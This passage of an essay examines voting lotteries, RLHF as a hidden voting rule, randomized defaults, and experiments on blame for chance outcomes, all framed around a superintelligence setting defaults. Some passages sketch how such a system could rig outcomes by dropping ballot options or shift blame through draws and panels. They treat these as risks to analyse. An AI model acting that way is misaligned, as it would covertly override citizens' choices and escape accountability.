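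The maximal lottery is not strategyproof. Suppose that 1 percent of voters, whose real ranking is B, C, A, pretend to prefer C to B. B's margin over C falls from 40 points to 38, and the other margins stay the same. A's chance falls from 57.1 to 55.9 percent, C's rises from 28.6 to 29.4 percent, and B's rises from 14.3 to 14.7 percent. These voters have improved their favourite's chances by ranking it second. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would lower B's chance from 25 to 24 percent.

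If one option beats every other in a direct vote, a maximal lottery picks it with certainty. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most real elections have such a winner, so the rule would usually amount to majority rule, with no random draw. They consider a lottery for the US presidency highly controversial but think one could suit a small group that often has to agree on a meeting place. The probabilities can also be used as shares of something divisible, such as time. If option A had a probability of 4/7, a country could make A the default in four out of seven towns without drawing lots.

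### The menu still matters

The odds depend on which options are on the ballot, as the same electorate shows:

| Options on the ballot | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A 45%, B 25%, C 30% | A 57%, B 14%, C 29% |
| A and B | A 60%, B 40% | A for certain |
| B and C | B 70%, C 30% | B for certain |
| A and C | A 45%, C 55% | C for certain |

If the superintelligence applied the maximal lottery honestly but could remove one option from the list, it could get any result it wanted. If it removed A, for example, B would become the default with 70 percent support, and every voter would have voted freely. Random dictatorship is less sensitive to such removals, but removing A would still raise B's chance from 25 to 70 percent.

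Splitting an option into two nearly identical versions raises its chances in a simple draw, but not under either of these rules. Under random dictatorship, the option's supporters divide between the versions, and their total stays the same. Brandl and colleagues show that such copies don't raise an option's chances under maximal lotteries either. Neither rule gives any chance to an option that everybody thinks worse than another, so adding such options changes nothing.

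Someone who dislikes a likely winner would therefore do better to leave it off the ballot. A rule that let any citizen add an option would help, since a superintelligence could not then quietly drop one. But people may not think of options that only the superintelligence knows about. A ballot with thousands of entries would also be hard to rank, and whoever shortened it would again control which options people could choose from.

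### Training language models this way

Researchers have recently proposed both rules for language models, whose developers also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

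*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the voting rule implicit in this method. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often each answer beats a randomly chosen rival. In the electorate above, 60 percent of voters prefer A to B and 45 percent prefer A to C, so A averages 52.5 percent. B averages 55 percent and C averages 42.5 percent. B therefore wins under Borda, although it has the lowest chance under both lotteries.

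Adding a near-copy of an option can also change which option has the highest Borda score. Suppose someone adds a near-copy of C that every voter ranks just below C. The averages become 50 percent for A, 60 for B and 61.7 for C, so C now wins, although no voter has changed how they rank A, B and C. Halpern and colleagues think this problem arises naturally with language models, which often produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings.

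Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose replacing RLHF's hidden Borda rule with a maximal lottery. In their example, two of five people rank red first, then green, then blue, while the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Borda scoring favours red by 7 points to 6, although most of the group prefers blue. A maximal lottery picks blue for certain. If majorities prefer red to green, green to blue and blue to red by equal margins, the lottery gives each colour a third of the answers, whereas RLHF would tend to settle on one of them by accident.

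Developers would not have to calculate the maximal lottery for every question, because Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates it. This method trains the model directly on pairwise preferences, without first turning them into scores, to produce a mix of answers that no other mix beats.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study random dictatorship instead. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers. Implementing random dictatorship literally would mean training an ideal model for every person and drawing one of them at random for each question. They prove that a single model can give every person the same expected welfare as this random draw.

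The single model works because language models already answer with some randomness. If 60 percent of people want one answer and 40 percent want another, drawing a person at random for each question produces the first answer 60 percent of the time. One model can learn to give that answer with the same frequency, so its own randomness replaces the random draw. The match is exact in most cases. When everybody agrees on every question, however, the model would have to be perfectly certain, and training can bring it as close to certainty as developers like but not all the way.

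Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if training and use involve the same mix of questions, ordinary RLHF has the same expected effect as answering each question by randomly drawing one of the people who labelled it and copying her choice. This is compatible with the Borda result because the two describe different uses of the learned scores. The Borda result matters most when developers push the model hard towards the highest-scoring answer, while the model in the other result chooses between two answers with the probabilities it has learned.

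Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, so it can do very badly. Suppose 99 people would each gain 1 unit of welfare from option X, and one person would gain 1,000 units from option Y. Picking Y produces 1,000 units. Random dictatorship picks X 99 percent of the time and produces about 108 units on average, while a coin toss between X and Y would produce about 550. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can deliver an arbitrarily small share of the achievable welfare, measured against a model that answers at random.

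Random dictatorship cannot easily take strength of feeling into account, because people would then have a reason to exaggerate. How much this matters depends on the population. On real data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the rule lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about what mattered and differed over how much it mattered. But among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, random dictatorship left some worse off than a model that answered at random would have, as did RLHF and the policy that maximized total welfare.

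Developers could instead set a minimum level of welfare for each person and maximize the total above it. In the chatbot data, this protected the people who had been worse off but lowered the average somewhat, and most of that drop was due to a few people with unusual preferences.

Citizens can watch lottery machines pick a panel or a ballot, and the person picked can explain her choice. If a superintelligence replaced the draw with a single model of everybody's preferences, there would be no public draw to watch, and outsiders could not easily tell whose preferences counted and by how much. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights given to people's preferences concentrate power in whoever sets them. They add that RLHF already sets such weights implicitly, through the choice of people who compare the answers.

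## Experiments on whether people keep a default they know is random

The calculations so far have treated stickiness, the share of people who keep whatever default they get, as fixed. But it might fall once people learn that their default was chosen at random. If it fell to zero, a randomized default would no longer influence anyone who knew about the draw. The closest tests of this use forms on which people say how doctors should treat them at the end of life.

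### A warning about the default

In an advance directive, a person states what treatment she wants if she becomes too ill to decide. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical one online. Participants chose an overall goal, either living as long as possible or relieving pain, and then accepted or declined each of five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. They could also leave any decision to somebody else. Some received a form with the answers favouring comfort already ticked, and the rest received one with the life-prolonging answers ticked. To change an answer, they had to tick another and add their initials.

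Some participants read about the defaults before they began and others only after they had finished. The warning explained what a default is and described both versions of the form, so participants knew that other people had started with the opposite answers. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing ticked. The philosopher Luc Bovens had written that such influences "typically work best in the dark", and psychologists had found that people resist threats to their freedom to choose. A warning might therefore have cancelled the effect of the default or even reversed it, but it did neither. Averaged over the five treatments, the shares choosing comfort were:

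| | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, no warning yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First answers, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second answers, no default, warned after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
| Second answers, no default, warned at the start | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

The gap equals the stickiness, so the warning reduced stickiness from about 17 percent to about 10 percent. If a separate coin toss set each person's default, the warning would reduce the share of people left with an answer they would not have chosen from about 8 percent to about 5 percent.

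The fall from 17 to 10 points could be chance, because the groups were small. The paper gives its sample as 758 people in one sentence and 1,027 in another. The university's press release, *Not Mere Trickery* (Rea, 2015), gives 758, and slides for a talk on the same study (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2014) list 216 *New York Times* readers and 543 Carnegie Mellon alumni, which is 759 people. But the published percentages fit groups of 125, 104, 133 and 124 people, or 486 in all, so it seems that many participants did not finish. When people had read the warning first, the default still had a statistically significant effect on the average of the five treatments, but dialysis was the only individual treatment on which the effect was significant.

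The gap in the second answers is harder to explain, because there was no longer a default and everyone had to enter each answer again. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the ticked answers may have led people to think of reasons in their favour, or that people wanted to be consistent or could not be bothered to reconsider. Asking people again without a default did not undo the effect of the first one.

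The default made no difference to the overall goal people chose. More than 75 percent of people in every group wanted comfort. Most people probably had a view about whether they would rather live longer or suffer less, but few would have thought much about dialysis. Under both defaults, people who had read the warning first also left fewer treatment decisions to somebody else, about 22 percent instead of 28. A warning about a default may therefore lead some people to make decisions they would otherwise have left to others.

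The participants were unpaid volunteers making imaginary choices. They were about 50 years old on average and more educated than the US population as a whole. Loewenstein and colleagues expect a larger effect among less educated people, because earlier research found that defaults had more influence on people of lower socioeconomic status. The researchers also warned participants only that they had been divided into two groups, not that the division was random, though many would have guessed that it was.

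### Seriously ill patients

Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, had already run a similar experiment with real directives. They recruited 132 outpatients aged 50 or over with incurable chest diseases such as lung cancer. The patients learned beforehand, from a nurse and a consent form, that the type of directive they received would be chosen at random and that they could choose any of the options. One type had the comfort-oriented answers already ticked, another had the life-extending answers ticked, and a third had nothing ticked.

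Among the 94 patients in the main analysis, 77 percent chose comfort as their goal when it was the default, 61 percent when there was no default, and 43 percent when life extension was the default. The 34-point gap between the two defaults is much larger than in the online experiment, even though these patients knew that chance had assigned the form. By the same reasoning as before, 34 percent of them kept whatever default they got. If the 43 percent who chose comfort against the default came from the 66 percent who decided for themselves, then about 65 percent of those active choosers (0.43/0.66) wanted comfort, which is close to the 61 percent who chose it with no default.

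After the patients had returned their forms, a researcher telephoned them, explained the defaults, read their choices back and asked if they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider. One changed only the person who would make decisions for him, and the other never returned a new form. Two months later, patients in all three groups were about equally satisfied with their planning. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about such care. If they have none, a random default would not override what they want.

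The telephone calls are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Patients were free to change their choices, but doing so took much more effort than ticking a different box at the start. A directive needed the signatures of two witnesses or a notary to be complete, so a patient who changed her mind had to collect them again. She might also have been reluctant to reopen an unpleasant subject with a stranger.

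More than a quarter of the patients never returned the form, and the ticked option also did not apply to them. If one of them became unable to decide, relatives and doctors would decide for her, as if she had never joined the study. A superintelligence's default would apply to people who do not respond, but the experiment measured only how a ticked box influenced those who completed the form.

*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports a larger trial at 20 clinics. Of 492 patients in the analysis, 264 returned valid directives. Among them, 63.5 percent chose comfort when it was the default, 49.5 percent with no default, and 37.5 percent when life extension was the default. The 26-point gap is smaller than in the earlier study, but the pattern is the same. Over a median of 18 months, the type of form had no detectable effect on clinical outcomes,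 including days spent out of hospital, quality of life and place of death.

Defaults also affect choices where fewer people want comfort-oriented care. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, 32.6 percent chose comfort-oriented care when it was the default, compared with 16.3 percent when the form had no default.

A fully disclosed draw would tell people both that chance had picked their default and what the other options in the draw were. Halpern's patients knew that chance had picked their default, but apparently learned exactly how the other forms differed only when the researcher telephoned. Loewenstein's participants knew about the other form but did not read about a draw. Stating both facts together might therefore weaken a default more than either study found.

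### Why people keep defaults, and what a draw would change

In *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013) tested how much it matters that people read a default as advice. Telling people that a default was drawn at random should stop them from reading it that way. In their laboratory game, players guessed whether a set of nine cards contained more red or more black cards, which were equally likely. Another player, who had her own clue to the answer, set the default. Guessers accepted it 90 percent of the time when her interests matched theirs, 74 percent when they matched only partly, and 58 percent when they did not match.

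An uninformative default would match players' own guesses about half the time, so the 58 percent suggests that they gave little weight to a default they had no reason to trust. A randomized default resembles this case, while a default chosen by a superintelligence that people believed to be benevolent and well informed would resemble the 90 percent case. Announcing that a default was chosen at random could therefore reduce its stickiness much more for a superintelligence than for a research team, whose opinion about dialysis people may not have trusted much anyway.

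But people don't follow defaults only for the information they convey. In the published version of this work, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) report that people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice.

Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues (2012), in *The default pull*, suggest that this is because a ticked option leads people to consider whether they want it, and so to think of reasons for liking it. These reasons can then influence even people who end up choosing something else. In their experiment, 82 students divided ten points, worth 25 cents each, between themselves and an anonymous partner. In each of four rounds, a computer listed 13 possible divisions in a new random order, and in three of the rounds the top one was already ticked. Nobody mentioned the tick, and several students did not notice it or thought it was an accident. Yet the average gift varied by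 as much as 17 percent of the total depending on which option was ticked. When the ticked option gave everything to the partner, students often chose an equal split. Knowing that the box had been ticked at random would not obviously stop people from thinking of reasons to like the ticked option.

People may also mind losing a default more than they would enjoy gaining the alternative. In Pennsylvania, where motorists had the full right to sue by default, 75 percent paid to keep it, while in New Jersey, where they did not, only 20 percent paid to get it. Even if the states had chosen their defaults by coin toss, Pennsylvanians might still have felt that they were giving something up by switching. People who ignore letters about their default will also ignore a letter explaining that it was chosen at random.

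Habit could also keep people following defaults after the reason for trusting them has gone. In a laboratory game in *Good Nudge Lullaby* (de Haan and Linde, 2018), one group of players had good defaults and another had random ones. *Default options can lead to poorer choices*, a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that even the players with random defaults chose them more often than other options. After 25 rounds, the good defaults became random too. The players used to good defaults were then more likely than the other group to follow the default, and did worse as a result. A superintelligence that set most defaults on their merits and a few at random could face the same problem. It would have to mark each random default clearly, and people might still accept it from habit.

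David Hagmann, who worked with Loewenstein on the warning experiment, defends disclosed defaults, but he told Rea that policymakers can use nudges without ethical concerns only if the default is the one "actually best for the individual". A random draw cannot guarantee that, so his argument would count against a random default whenever the policymaker knew which option was best.

### Prices taken from a random number

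A random number may influence what people think they want even when it is not a default. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students to write the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of several goods, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and then gave the most they would pay. The fifth of the students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But the students largely agreed about which of two similar goods was worth more, so someone who saw only one student's offers would have found them sensible and could not have guessed that an irrelevant number had set their level.

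Later researchers found weaker effects. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that random prices had little influence on how people valued ordinary goods and lotteries. Two years later Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people said how much money they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. They found a smaller effect that could have been chance. In 2020 Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a plainly random price, and the price made no clear difference to how they valued the wine.

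The keyboard figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a random number influences people who know where it came from. But the weak results for prices do not show that a randomized default would also have little effect, because a default does more than suggest a number.

### Following a coin

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) studied people who wanted chance to decide, whereas participants in the experiments above had not asked for their random starting point. The economist Steven Levitt set up a website where anyone struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go on a diet, could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and the site encouraged users to follow the coin within two months. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year and surveyed the users two and six months after they tossed.

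After two months, 63 percent of those who replied had followed the coin toss, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if it had no influence. People who got heads were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails. For important decisions, such as leaving a job, 56 percent had followed the coin, compared with more than 67 percent for less important ones. Even among people who had been certain beforehand that they would make the change, about 80 percent did so after heads, but fewer than half did after tails.

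Levitt also used the coin to estimate whether making a change made people happier. People who change differ in many ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. But the people who got heads were on average like those who got tails, and differed only in what the coin told them. If the coin influenced their happiness only by influencing what they did, the effect of a change is

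(happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

Levitt estimated that people who made a change because of the coin toss were 0.476 points happier on a ten-point scale six months later. Heads raised the share who changed by about 21 percentage points, so people who got heads were only about 0.1 points happier on average. All of the benefit came from important decisions, for which he estimated a gain of a full standard deviation. At two months he found no clear effect. He concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes, since someone who is truly undecided should on average be equally happy either way. This counts against the usual default of leaving things as they are, and a coin toss might be better for a person who cannot decide whether to leave her job.

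The estimate applies only to people whose behaviour the coin changed, and Levitt's users were unusual. Many came to the site through *Freakonomics*, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. All of them had chosen to toss a coin about a decision in their own lives. Only 8,159 people completed the six-month survey, and those who had followed the coin may have been more likely to reply. Levitt thinks his figures for how many people followed the coin are probably too high. The coin was also not a default, because a user who ignored it carried on as before.

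Other people are less willing to use a coin. Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder (2020), in *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny?*, asked Swiss students to describe a difficult decision they were facing and invited some of them to use a coin toss. Of the 106 students invited, 56.6 percent did not want to, even though the instructions said they would still decide for themselves. Earlier research that Jaffé and colleagues cite suggests this is because people feel that using a coin toss conflicts with their personal responsibility for a decision, even though they find it fair.

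The students saw the result of a toss anyway, and 77 percent had an immediate feeling about it, such as relief or disappointment. In a separate survey of 461 people, 210 had used a coin to make a decision, and about two-thirds of those said a toss had at least once made them suddenly realize what they really wanted. The last time they tossed a coin, 55 percent followed the result and 24 percent did the opposite.

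A randomized default could help people in the same way. Someone who is disappointed to learn that the draw gave her option B has found out that she wants A, and can switch. But this works only for people who read the notice and care enough to react. Defaults matter most to people who never reply, and everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Evidence about people who never reply has to come from elsewhere, such as public health insurance programmes that assign some members to plans at random.

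## Experiments and surveys on who is held responsible for a random outcome

A random draw will sometimes leave people with a bad default. They may blame the superintelligence that held the draw, or they may blame bad luck. Economists have studied a similar question in laboratory games, where a player can roll a die instead of making an unfair choice, and the people who lose out can then punish that player.

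### Letting a die make an unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. In each group, player A chose between two ways to divide 20 points. The fair split gave everyone 5, and the unfair split gave players A and B 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. In one version of the game, A could also leave the choice to a computerized die, and everyone knew it had a 40 percent chance of producing the unfair split. In another version, A could hand the choice to B.

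Afterwards one receiver could pay a point to take up to seven points from the other players. The receivers had said beforehand what they would do in every possible situation, so Bartling and Fischbacher could compare how the same people reacted to each. They interpret the points that receivers took from a player as a sign of how responsible the receivers thought that player was. The averages were:

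| What happened | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| *Version with the die* | | |
| A chose the unfair split | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A used the die, which picked the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A used the die, which picked the fair split | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| *Version where B could choose* | | |
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A let B choose, and B chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
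| A let B choose, and B chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Using the die reduced A's punishment for an unfair result by about a third, but A still lost far more points than anyone else. Handing the choice to B reduced A's punishment by about 70 percent. The blame mostly moved to B, and receivers took about 5 points from the two players together whichever of them had been unfair. Receivers could not take points from the die, and after an unfair throw they took 3.7 points from A and B together, about a quarter less than the 5.0 they took when A had chosen the unfair split.

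Receivers also cared how the die landed. They took 2.98 points from A when it gave the unfair split and 0.56 when it gave the fair one, although A had done the same thing in both cases. On average, A lost about 1.5 points for using the die (0.4 × 2.98 + 0.6 × 0.56). This is about a third of what A lost for choosing the unfair split directly, which is roughly in line with the 40 percent risk A had taken.

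The players seem to have anticipated this. When receivers could not punish, 17 percent of the As let B choose, but 56 percent did so when receivers could. In the version with the die, 39 percent of the As used it. Using the die earned A the most on average, 5.07 points, against 4.82 for choosing the fair split and 4.36 for the unfair one. A player could therefore profit by gambling with the receivers' money, partly because the receivers were more lenient towards a gamble. People would have reason to be suspicious of a ruler that held a draw and stood to gain from one of the options.

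### A measure of responsibility

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a formula to predict the punishments. It starts with an observer's estimate of how likely the bad result is before anyone moves. Each player's move can raise or lower that probability. If the bad result happens, a player's responsibility is her share of all the increases that players caused. Increases caused by chance do not count, because Bartling and Fischbacher assume only people can be responsible. If the bad result does not happen, everyone's responsibility is 0.

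If A chooses the unfair split, A alone raises the probability of that split and so scores 1. If A lets B choose and B chooses the unfair split, A scores 0.02 and B scores 0.98. Most observers expected people in the two roles to behave alike, so handing over the choice hardly changes the probability, and B's choice then raises it to 100 percent.

An A whose die picks the unfair split scores 0.5. For any particular observer the score is either 0 or 1, so this doesn't mean that anyone thought A was half responsible. Suppose an observer expects 10 percent of As to choose the unfair split, 50 percent to use the die and 40 percent to choose the fair split. Before A moves, the probability of an unfair result is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 30 percent. Using the die raises it to 40 percent. The throw then raises it to 100 percent, but that increase doesn't count. A is therefore the only player who raised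 the probability, and scores 1 for this observer.

Suppose another observer expects 30 percent of As to choose the unfair split, 50 percent to use the die and only 20 percent to choose the fair split. The probability of the unfair split starts at 50 percent. Using the die lowers it to 40 percent, so A scores 0, even if the die picks the unfair split. In general, A scores 0 if the observer expects more than 40 percent of the As who decide for themselves to be unfair. Bartling and Fischbacher asked 32 other students to guess how people had played. Exactly half expected more than 40 percent, so the average score is 0.5.

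By this measure, the more people trust a superintelligence to choose well, the less a draw excuses it. Suppose it tosses a coin between two defaults, one of which is clearly worse. If people thought it would pick the worse one only 1 percent of the time without the toss, the toss raises that probability to 50 percent, and the superintelligence is fully responsible for a bad result. If they thought it would pick the worse one 70 percent of the time, the toss lowers the probability to 50 percent, and the superintelligence is not responsible at all. The dividing line is 50 percent, as it was for the official in Stone's test.

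The measure explained 42 percent of the variation in punishment, compared with 21 percent for a model based only on whether the result was unfair, 29 percent for one based on how unkind each player's action was, and 37 percent for one that combined the two. But the measure underestimates how much receivers blamed A for giving up the choice. Its best-fitting line predicts that A would lose about 2.3 points after an unfair throw and 0.5 after an unfair choice by B. The actual losses were 2.98 and 1.31 points.

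### Intermediaries and preselected options

Receivers may have punished B so heavily because B could have chosen the fair split. In Oexl and Grossman's *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, the player in A's position could choose a split directly or hand the decision to an intermediary who could only choose between two unfair splits. Receivers still punished this player less for delegating than for choosing an unfair split directly, and delegating left the player with more money. Receivers punished the intermediary more than when he had played no part. In another version, the intermediary could only start a random selection between the two unfair splits, and receivers punished him no more than when he had played no part.

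These results suggest a risk in sortition. A superintelligence that gave a citizens' panel two bad defaults to choose from might shift some of the blame onto the panel. People would probably be more lenient towards an official who only started the machine that drew the default.

Bartling and Fischbacher also tried a milder restriction. A could choose the fair split or let B choose, but could not choose the unfair split. When B chose the unfair split, A lost 1.53 points, about the same as before. If a ruler's own rules forbade it to set a bad default, people might be similarly lenient when it let others set one.

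Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, studied a related game with a preselected option. Three players voted in turn on whether to divide 30 points equally among six people or take 9 each and leave the other three with 1 each. Two matching votes decided the outcome. One option was already marked on the screen and counted as the player's vote if she did nothing for 30 seconds. The three recipients could then punish each voter. In an earlier game of this kind without a preselected option, recipients gave the heaviest punishment to the player who cast the deciding vote. Among Kraus's 270 participants in Hamburg, recipients took more from the first player to vote for the unequal split (2.30 points on average) than from the player whose vote decided it (1.82).

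Preselecting the unequal split partly protected the player who cast the deciding vote for it from punishment, but protected no one else, including the first player to vote for it. In one of Kraus's estimates, casting the deciding vote for the unequal split added 0.51 points of punishment when that split was preselected and 0.95 when the equal split was. After accounting for how each player had voted and who had voted first or settled the result, Kraus found that the preselected option made no clear difference to punishment overall. These estimates rest on few cases because the groups chose the unequal split in only 54 of 270 rounds.

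Kraus's results suggest that people may be a little more lenient towards someone who lets a preselected option stand, so a superintelligence might hope to escape blame by leaving an old default in place instead of drawing a new one. But the players in her game had 30 seconds to think, while a superintelligence could have changed the default at any time.

Kraus also varied how voters were chosen. In some sessions she assigned the roles at random, and in others the people with the best school-leaving grades became voters. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated random assignment 5.44 for legitimacy and assignment by grades 2.57. Yet recipients punished the two kinds of voters about equally. Choosing a panel at random may therefore convince people that its members have a right to decide without making people more forgiving of a bad decision.

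### What punishment in a game can show

The evidence that a die reduces blame is fairly strong. The same receivers stated their punishments for an unfair choice (4.64 points) and for an unfair result from a die (2.98 points), so the gap cannot come from differences between groups of people. They also had to pay to punish, which makes their answers more credible than survey answers. The comparison between the die and player B is weaker, because different students played the two versions several months apart.

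The size of the punishments is less informative, because a receiver paid one point whether she took one point from the others or seven. Anyone annoyed enough to punish at all might as well have taken several. In the version where B could choose, 29 of 71 receivers said they would take all seven points from an A who chose the unfair split, while 19 would take nothing from anyone. An average of 4 points therefore partly reflects a mix of outraged receivers and indifferent ones.

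Receivers may also have taken points for reasons other than blame. In the version with the die, B never made a decision, yet receivers took 0.68 points from B when the die picked the unfair split. They may have disliked that B had 9 points while they had 1. The same dislike presumably explains some of A's losses.

People can also blame others for outcomes they know are due to chance. In *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), an agent chose between a lottery and a safe investment on behalf of another player, who received the payment and then decided how much money the agent should get. Players blamed agents for the lottery's outcome, whether or not the agent had chosen the lottery.

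*Why Blame?*, a University of Melbourne summary of this research, suggests that people may be judging decisions by their outcomes out of a habit that makes sense in other situations. If a risky venture pays $30 instead of nothing, it was probably more promising than it looked, so whoever turned it down may have been careless. The result of a fair die gives no information about the person who threw it, but people may react as if it did. A superintelligence that held a fair draw could be blamed in the same way when the draw went badly.

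The game also differs from setting defaults in ways that matter for blame. Player A gained from the unfair split and could have chosen a fair one outright, so using the die was a selfish gamble. A benevolent superintelligence would gain nothing from a bad default, and for some defaults no option would be good for everyone. Receivers might be much more forgiving of a player who threw a die to decide which of them got the only prize. On the other hand, A knew only the odds, whereas a superintelligence might know which option was better and still choose at random.

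Even a perfect measure of blame would show only whom people hold responsible, and people could be wrong about that. The experiments also don't establish that chance itself cannot be responsible, because Bartling and Fischbacher built that assumption into their measure. They say they did not intend the measure to capture everything that responsibility means.

### Refusing to toss a coin

Punishment follows a bad result, but people may object to a draw before it takes place. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, gave students in the Netherlands a story about two accident victims who will die without intensive care. There is only one free bed. One patient is a woman of 69, and the other is a man of 32 who caused the accident but has longer to live. Some students had to judge whether the arguments for one patient were stronger, and 59 percent said they were equally strong. Others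 had to decide what to do, and only 17 percent chose to toss a coin, even though a doctor in their version of the story recommended it. The same gap appeared in other life-and-death cases, but not in trivial ones:

| Decision | Judged both sides equal | Would toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the hospital bed | 59% | 17% |
| Who gets the bed, when asked what is fairest | 76% | 36% |
| Which of two patients gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
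| Whose name comes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether two friends go to a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

The students' willingness to leave the hospital bed to chance depended on how Keren and Teigen worded the last option. When it was to toss a coin, 30 percent chose it. When it was to "use a random device", 67 percent did, and when it was to give both patients an equal chance, 78 percent did. Yet in another experiment, students who had to pick among specific random methods, such as drawing a name or choosing a room number, most often preferred the coin and thought it the fairest. They seem to accept equal chances in principle but recoil from watching a chance event decide who lives. Surveys about random defaults are therefore hard to interpret, since a ruler could win approval for "equal chances" from people who would object to the draw itself.

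Making the two patients more alike did little to make a coin toss more acceptable. When both were middle-aged women and the story gave no reason to prefer either, students who saw only that story rated the acceptability of a coin toss at about 3 out of 10, the same as for the original pair. Ratings were higher, at 5.5, only among students who had already seen the original pair. Emphasizing how firmly the doctors disagreed had more effect, raising the share who would toss a coin from 23 to 48 percent.

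Keren and Teigen also asked about a doctor who has to allocate the kidney and realizes that one of the patients is a distant relative. Participants rated tossing a coin 5.5 out of 10 on average, up from 3.7 when the doctor knew neither patient. This made it about as acceptable as giving the kidney to one of the patients directly. The result fits Stone's view that lotteries are useful for keeping bad reasons out. It also matches the pattern in Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, where a draw looks better when people distrust whoever would otherwise decide. A random default would be easier to justify for a superintelligence that people suspected of favouring some group than for one they considered impartial.

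Responsibility may partly explain the aversion. Keren and Teigen argue that someone who decides to toss a coin is responsible for that decision, but they call responsibility for the result "a very tricky issue". They cite earlier research in which people imagined dividing an estate between two sisters who both wanted the same piano. Sixty-three percent preferred to have someone else toss a coin for it, and 29 percent preferred to decide themselves. Because someone else would toss the coin, that person could share the responsibility.

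Keren and Teigen tell a similar story about themselves. One of them asked a colleague to toss a coin to settle the order of their names on an article. She knew them both and was reluctant, so she had someone else decide which of them was heads before tossing the coin herself. Elster suggested dividing the task this way to prevent cheating, but she did it to avoid being solely responsible for the result.

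Keren and Teigen also describe an experiment, unpublished at the time, that is closer to the case of a superintelligence, since most defaults do not make people compete for a hospital bed. A doctor who cannot decide between two treatments for a single cancer patient tosses a coin. Nobody else loses, so the coin cannot be unfair to a rival, but people still strongly disliked it. They may feel that a doctor owes a patient a reason, and they could feel the same about whoever sets their defaults.

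### Surveys on lotteries for medical care and nuclear waste

Larger surveys, not limited to students in one country, also find limited support for lotteries. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021 about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and only 500 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. Half of the respondents read that the clinic would draw 500 names from a container. The other half read that independent physicians, who did not know the nurses, would study their medical histories and select those they thought would benefit most. Respondents rated how appropriate the method they read about was, from 0 to 100.

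The lottery's average rating was 37 and the committee's was 61. The committee was rated higher in every country, but ratings of the lottery varied much more between countries, from 21 in Chile and 22 in France to 50 in the United States, 61 in China and 62 in India. In India the lottery was within 8 points of the committee, a gap that could be due to chance. People on the political right rated the lottery at 50 on average, and people on the left at 28.

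The committee in this survey was impartial and well informed, as a benevolent superintelligence is supposed to be. Thomas and colleagues point out that their wording may have made the committee's task sound easier than it is, and that support for the committee might have been lower if people had known how hard it is to tell which nurses would benefit most. A superintelligence might be able to tell, and the preference for a deliberate choice could then be even stronger.

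Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked 1,998 people, mostly in Europe and North America, to rate eight ways of deciding who gets the only ventilator. On a scale from 1 to 6, a lottery was rated lowest, with an average of 2.4, and giving priority to the patient most likely to survive averaged 5.0. The same people also chose between pairs of imaginary patients. In five of the pairs they could leave the choice to chance, and they did so 20 percent of the time. The patients in each pair usually differed in several ways, including age and chance of survival, so the choice was seldom close. Even so, 62 percent of people used the lottery at least once, which suggests that many who dislike lotteries as a general policy still want one available for some cases.

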